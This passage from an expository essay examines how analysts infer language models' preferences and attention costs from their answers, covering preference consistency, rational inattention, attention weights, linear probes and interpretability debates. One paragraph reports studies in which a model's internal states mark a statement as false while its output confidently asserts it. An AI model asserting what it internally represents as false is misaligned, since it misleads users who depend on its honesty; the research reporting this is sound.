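The choice of the better offer carries over from one type of question to the other more reliably than the dollar amounts do. But the last column counts a reversal only when both estimates clearly differ from zero, so there may be more reversals than it shows.

Qwen seems the most consistent because it has the fewest inconsistent groups, but it also has the largest error for hotels. Noisy answers could explain both, because they increase the error and make it harder to show that an inconsistency is real.

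Ford and colleagues also compared each language model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers for two smaller steps through an intermediate offer. The two amounts differed significantly in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the preferred offer reversed in at most 4%.

The test assumes that every dollar matters equally to the customer, so a tight budget could break the pattern even if the preferences are consistent. It also includes no human answers for comparison. People give inconsistent dollar amounts too, and it is unclear whether language models are worse.

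### Wording and order

Paraphrasing an instruction often preserves the ranking of inferred preferences but changes their estimated values. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts a price on sales cues that influence GPT-4o when it shops, and repeats the measurement with four versions of the same instruction. The four strengths of the cue "other customers bought this" stayed in the same order in every version. But the value of the second-strongest ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%, and in one version it overtook a cue about gains and losses that had ranked above it.

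A model's preferences can depend more on the purpose of a text than on its wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries it preferred, in contexts such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. It collected 63,000 answers for each wording, with the countries presented in both orders. Changing the context shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did.

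Other results are less favourable to a fixed utility function. Buchanan (2026) reports that, in a study with Joshua Foster, twelve language models avoided investments that were clearly worse than an alternative, but their preferences failed tests of consistency across prompts. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied forced choices of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had used. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated the coherence of language models' values, although models with time to reason were less incoherent.

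Order and wording do not explain all of the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, using four prompts and both orders of the options. Even with the prompt and order fixed, the choices violated *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

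Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering with random noise can explain the choices holds only if the noise is equally large for every option. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the condition that a higher-ranked option must beat any third option at least as often as a lower-ranked one does. For example, if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 24, 0.1 and 0.1, B beats C 99% of the time but A beats C only 66% of the time.

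*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets a weaker requirement, that one fixed order must agree with each choice at least half the time. The example meets this requirement, but a true cycle does not. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

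They explain cycles by supposing that the language model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them each time it answers. If the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. In most cases, their mixture model predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single utility function. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and populations.

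A model that gives several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values, because multiple orderings also appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, ranked Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and forty-first in the main one.

### Scoring inconsistency

*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes turning inconsistencies into penalties that developers could measure or use in training. The August 2026 version describes three:

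- **Beliefs:** If a language model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10. It would lose 10 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which is 5 cents here.
- **Spending:** The penalty is based on how much the analyst has to shrink the budgets in Afriat's test before the contradictions disappear.
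- **Decisions under uncertainty:** The language model divides money among assets that pay out in different states. The penalty is zero if a single set of beliefs and a single utility function explain all the choices.

The note contains no new experiments or interventions, and Andrews found no earlier use of the third test on language models. But he cites evidence that training can help. In one case, fine-tuning a forecasting network on artificial data that satisfied the spending test substantially improved its predictions of consumer choices.

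A zero penalty shows only that the tested choices are consistent with each other. How much this implies about stability depends on which choices the analyst pools. Andrews recommends giving the language model one role per batch of questions, since there is no clear reason for a "forecaster" and an "economist" to agree. But he counts contradictions between paraphrases as violations.

### No fixed utility, or missing context?

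A language model's choices may be unstable because it has no fixed utility function. If so, changes that carry no relevant information should often affect its choices, and their effect in one task should not help predict their effect in another.

The other explanation is that the network's utility function depends on something the analyst left out, such as who owned the money before the split. In that case, irrelevant changes should have little effect, and a relevant feature should have a similar effect wherever it appears.

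The country comparisons fit the second explanation better, because context mattered much more than paraphrasing. The disguised dictator games seem to fit it too, since Cook and colleagues designed some of the disguises to increase social distance, and people are also less generous to strangers.

However, their data include a more direct test, in which the language model advises someone selling leftover yen on how large a discount to offer a buyer, who is either a best friend or an acquaintance. If social distance were the missing feature, the models should recommend a larger discount for the friend. None of the five language models tested recommended significantly different discounts for the two buyers, and the estimated differences were at most about 2 percentage points.

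Ford and colleagues' results are also hard to attribute to missing context. The customer and the items stay the same, so this explanation would require the customer's values to depend on how someone asks about them.

An analyst can always make the second explanation fit the data by adding more context. In the hotel example, a view could be worth $30 under wording A and $10 under wording B. These values fit every choice, but they don't predict choices under a third wording, which would need its own value. The same freedom lets any set of error tables pass the test when each network has its own utilities.

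An analyst can test a claim about the effects of context once they limit how context can act. Suppose that under a casual prompt a view is worth $30 to a holiday traveller and $10 to a business traveller, and that under a formal prompt it is worth $24 to a holiday traveller. If the effects of traveller type and prompt tone add up, the view should be worth $4 to a business traveller under a formal prompt. A measured value of $20 would refute this model. The analyst could then add a separate effect for formal business prompts, but that would only restate the fourth measurement, and they would need a new environment to test the revised model.

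## What these models can say about attention inside a network

An inferred information cost does not measure what happens inside a network, even though rational inattention and language models both use the term "attention". Zhao and Abdi come close to treating it as such a measurement when they introduce their model, writing that the attention mechanism in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, handles the acquisition of information. But in their conclusion they concede that "internal attention and reasoning details are not observable", and they describe λ only "heuristically" as a cost of reading the text. Pattanayak and colleagues are also cautious about image classifiers, and say that the attention strategy "abstractly" represents the features a network has learned.

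### Two meanings of attention

An economist's attention strategy, as before, gives the probability of each signal in each state.

A transformer's attention weights control how information moves between positions in a single input. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It has many *attention heads*, each of which updates a position by mixing in information from others. For the position t that it is updating, a head computes a query q_t. For every position i that it can read, it computes a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight on position i is

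w_i = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all positions)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σ_i w_i v_i.

Suppose a head is updating the last word of "the film was not good". If q_t · k_i / √d is 2 for "not" and 0 for the other four words, the head takes 65% of its mixture from "not" and about 9% from each of the others.

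| | Attention strategy | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How signals depend on the true state | How much each position contributes to a mixture |
| What it applies to | A whole network, over many inputs | One head, at one position of one input |
| How analysts obtain it | They infer it from an error table | They compute it from the network's parameters and the input |

Neither quantity determines the other. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so setting all of a head's values to zero leaves its weights unchanged but stops it from passing on information. A network that relied on this head could no longer tell the classes apart. LeNet, AlexNet and VGG16 have no attention layers, but the economic model still assigns each of them an attention strategy.

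### A shared formula

The two kinds of attention do have some mathematics in common. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, point out that the formula for attention weights has the same form as Matějka and McKay's choice rule. They show that the weights maximise

Σ_i w_i (q_t · k_i) + √d × entropy of the weights

and call this a problem of the rational inattention type. The entropy is highest when a head spreads its weights evenly. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the weights from the same trade-off, and *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) shows that rational inattention also belongs to this family of optimisation problems.

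The mathematics is right, but the variables mean different things. An attention weight depends on how well a position's key matches a query, whereas the choice rule compares answers by their utility in a given state. The attention formula also has no true state or prior. The penalties differ because mutual information compares the answers in each state with the average over all states, while the entropy term is computed from one set of weights for one input. Exponential formulas of this kind appear whenever something maximises an average score plus a multiple of entropy, so a shared formula is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

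The number that corresponds to λ, √d, is also fixed in advance. If the queries have 64 entries, √d is 8 in every head, however many mistakes the network makes.

Nguyen and Zhu also propose a measure of how rational a head is. It approaches zero when the head puts all its weight on one position and reaches its maximum when the weights are even. They suggest that values near zero may indicate a more rational response, but say this needs empirical study. Concentrated attention is not always better, though. For example, a head that determines whether a review contains more positive words than negative ones should weight all those words equally.

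### Two classifiers with the same error table

An analyst who sees only a network's answers can't tell where inside the network information is lost. Two small hypothetical classifiers illustrate this. Suppose every ship has a visible hull and no truck does, and 70% of ships and 10% of trucks appear against a blue background.

The *early-loss* classifier has an inner layer that records only whether the background is blue. It answers "ship" if it is.

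The *late-loss* classifier has an inner layer that records both the background and the hull. Its final layer multiplies the background by 1 and the hull by 0, so it also outputs "ship" only if the background is blue.

| | Early-loss | Late-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ships labelled correctly | 70% | 70% |
| Trucks labelled correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Information about the class in the answers | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |
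| Information about the class in the inner layer | 0.30 bits | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy of a probe on the inner layer | 80% | 100% |

The classifiers agree on every picture, so their error tables are the same at every level of input noise. Any method that uses only error tables and a prior must assign them the same information cost.

The analyst does learn a lower bound on the information in each inner layer. A network computes its answer from its inner layers, so the answer can't contain more information about the state than those layers do (the *data-processing inequality*). Each inner layer must therefore contain at least 0.30 bits.

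Rational inattention rules out the late-loss classifier by assumption, as it did the truck-favouring network. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) explains that an optimal agent does not acquire information that changes neither its choice nor its utility.

Swapping the two multipliers in the final layer, so that the background counts for 0 and the hull for 1, would make the late-loss classifier perfect, but no change to that layer could raise the early-loss classifier above 80%. An engineer who interpreted the inferred cost as difficulty in perceiving ships might therefore retrain the wrong part of the network.

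Language models often seem to lose information late in processing. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe to recover the correct answer from a model's activations and another to recover the answer the model would give. The activations contained both, but the two often differed. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three language models and found on average 40% more factual knowledge, in relative terms, when it scored answers using the models' internal states than when it used only their outputs. In some cases, a model almost never produced an answer that its internal states ranked correctly, even over many attempts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists similar findings, including cases where a model's internal states indicate that a statement is false but its output confidently asserts it.

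How much a network "perceives" depends on how powerful a probe we allow. The original pixels contain all the information about the class, so an unrestricted probe could recover it from the input of either classifier. Researchers usually use linear probes, which measure how much information is easy to extract at a given layer.

### Preferences and decision procedures

Inferring utilities raises a related problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

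They wrote about people, but their argument also applies to networks. Three simple descriptions fit any deterministic classifier:

- It values nothing and follows a fixed rule that produces its labels.
- It values exactly the labels it gives, and always picks the label it values most.
- It assigns a negative value to exactly the labels it gives, and always picks the label it values least.

Preferring the simplest description that fits does little to separate the three above, because all three are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits must also produce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three descriptions needs only a few extra lines of code on top of the behaviour.

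We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise where it maximised. This adds very little to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

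One objection is that the argument would also rule out discovering laws of physics. We could describe the history of the universe using simple laws and initial conditions, or using a "law" that lists everything that happens. The list is not simpler if the shortest way to produce it uses the real laws. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might use the person's actual preferences and planner. Showing that this pair is complex does not show that something simpler produces the same behaviour.

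I think this is a good objection to the conjecture, but it does not solve the problem of reversed signs. In a physical theory, two reversals that cancel out leave all the predictions the same, so it hardly matters which version we use. But a machine built to satisfy the reversed reward function would do the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions* about rewards or rationality, which observation can't supply. Rational inattention is one, because it requires the planner to maximise expected utility minus an information cost. This requirement excludes the third description but not the other two. Constant utilities satisfy it, as do utilities that reward a network for whatever it already does. Observing the network in more environments doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already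 knows what the agent would do in every situation.

### Do attention weights explain answers?

Researchers can directly inspect the attention weights of a downloadable transformer. In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a network's answers. The debate was mostly about *LSTMs* with a single attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

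In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights are a good explanation of a prediction only if words with high weights matter most to it. They measured a word's importance by deleting it and by calculating how sensitive the prediction was to it. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and importance was only 0.30 by the deletion measure and about 0.37 by the sensitivity measure.

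Second, different weights should lead to different predictions. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction barely changed.

A likely reason is that an LSTM's representation of each word also contains information about its neighbours. A head that attends to "was" may therefore receive information about "waste". In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity was 0.65. Transformers also mix positions in every layer, so a high weight in a later layer need not mean that the word at that position was important.

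Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and reached the more moderate conclusion that attention gives only a noisy indication of which parts of the input matter.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The average film review has 179 tokens, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one prediction. The economic test is easy to pass for the same reason if the utilities can be chosen freely.

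They therefore trained a network to produce different attention weights while making similar predictions. Then they gave several sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table shows F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and have a maximum of 1:

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, even weights | Simple network, even weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
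|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's own weights helped the simple network in all four tasks. The alternative weights were much worse in three tasks but just as good for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

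They also tested two news tasks, where equal attention weights lowered the LSTM's F1 score by less than 0.01. So networks with very different attention weights can have almost the same accuracy. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later overview of the debate found that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

In more recent methods, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its answers. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes *activation patching*, in which researchers record a model's activations while it correctly names the capital of France, then insert them while it processes a different question. If the answer changes, the inserted activations influence it.

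*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach to study what raises or lowers a language model's judgements of jealousy. It shifts activations in directions that represent possible causes of jealousy. A large enough shift in any direction could disrupt the answers, so the paper compares the effects with those of shifts in a placebo direction, which represents days of the week.

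### An experiment to connect behaviour and activations

Researchers could use these methods to test whether a fitted information cost corresponds to anything inside a network. The hate-speech task would be suitable, with a language model whose weights are public:

1. Distort comments at several noise levels, and have people label what each damaged comment still conveys.
2. Have the language model classify the comments one at a time, and calculate λ separately for each noise level, using the new human labels as the states.
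3. Train linear probes to recover these labels from the activations in each layer, and test them on other comments.
4. Change the activations along the direction that a probe has identified, and calculate λ again.

A correlation between λ and the probes' errors across noise levels would not be enough to show that they are directly connected. Noise makes both the network and the probes less accurate, so λ and the errors would probably rise together anyway. Comparing different prompts at the same noise level would be more informative, because it would show whether prompts with a higher λ also leave less information in the activations. If λ rises while the probes recover as much as before, the network is losing the information late.

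The intervention allows a numerical prediction. Suppose both classes are equally common and the network is right 90% of the time, so λ is 0.455. The researchers pick 10% of the comments at random and reverse the part of the activations that indicates the class. If the network's answers depend on the class only through this part, its accuracy should fall to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and λ should rise to 0.66. If the network does not use this part, λ should stay at 0.455. An equally large change in an unrelated direction would serve as the placebo.

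A successful prediction would show that λ tracks information the network uses, but not that the network weighs this information against a cost. To test that, the researchers could tell the language model that mistakes are especially serious. Most language models process text from left to right, so a warning placed before a comment can change how the network encodes the comment, while one placed after it can only change how the network uses that encoding. If only the earlier warning improves accuracy, and the probes also recover more information, the network is encoding more information when mistakes matter more, as rational inattention predicts.

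No published study seems to compare fitted information costs with probes in this way. The closest may be *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which used activations to predict how closely a language model reproduced people's choices in five cognitive experiments. The predictions were significant in all five, but the relevant activations differed between tasks. The study concerns how well a language model imitates people, not the model's own information costs.

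### Using the models without claims about mechanism

For many purposes, it doesn't matter where a network loses information. A platform that wants to know how much hate speech its classifier will miss needs accurate predictions of the classifier's answers. Such an audit would rightly give the early-loss and late-loss classifiers the same result, because they make the same mistakes.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach from psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements depend on physical stimuli. It fits models with an internal estimate and random response noise to language models' answers, and describes this as effective when only inputs and outputs are visible. It examines how behaviour changes when the conditions change, rather than relying on how well a fitted model matches the answers under fixed conditions.

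Economists also often leave the mechanism unspecified. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* notes that analysts can calculate choice probabilities without working out which signals the agent receives. Zhao and Abdi add that labels are much cheaper to collect than written justifications for every decision.

This defence is sound as long as the predictions concern the same network and the behavioural model predicts better than simpler summaries of the error tables. It doesn't support Zhao and Abdi's statement that a language model with a higher λ "pays less attention to the data", because λ, like the pseudo-costs of the X-ray classifiers, may not correspond to anything inside the network. A behavioural model also can't predict what happens when someone modifies the network. If a platform retrained only the final layer of each of the two ship and truck classifiers, one could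 become perfect while the other could not improve, even though their error tables were identical before the retraining.
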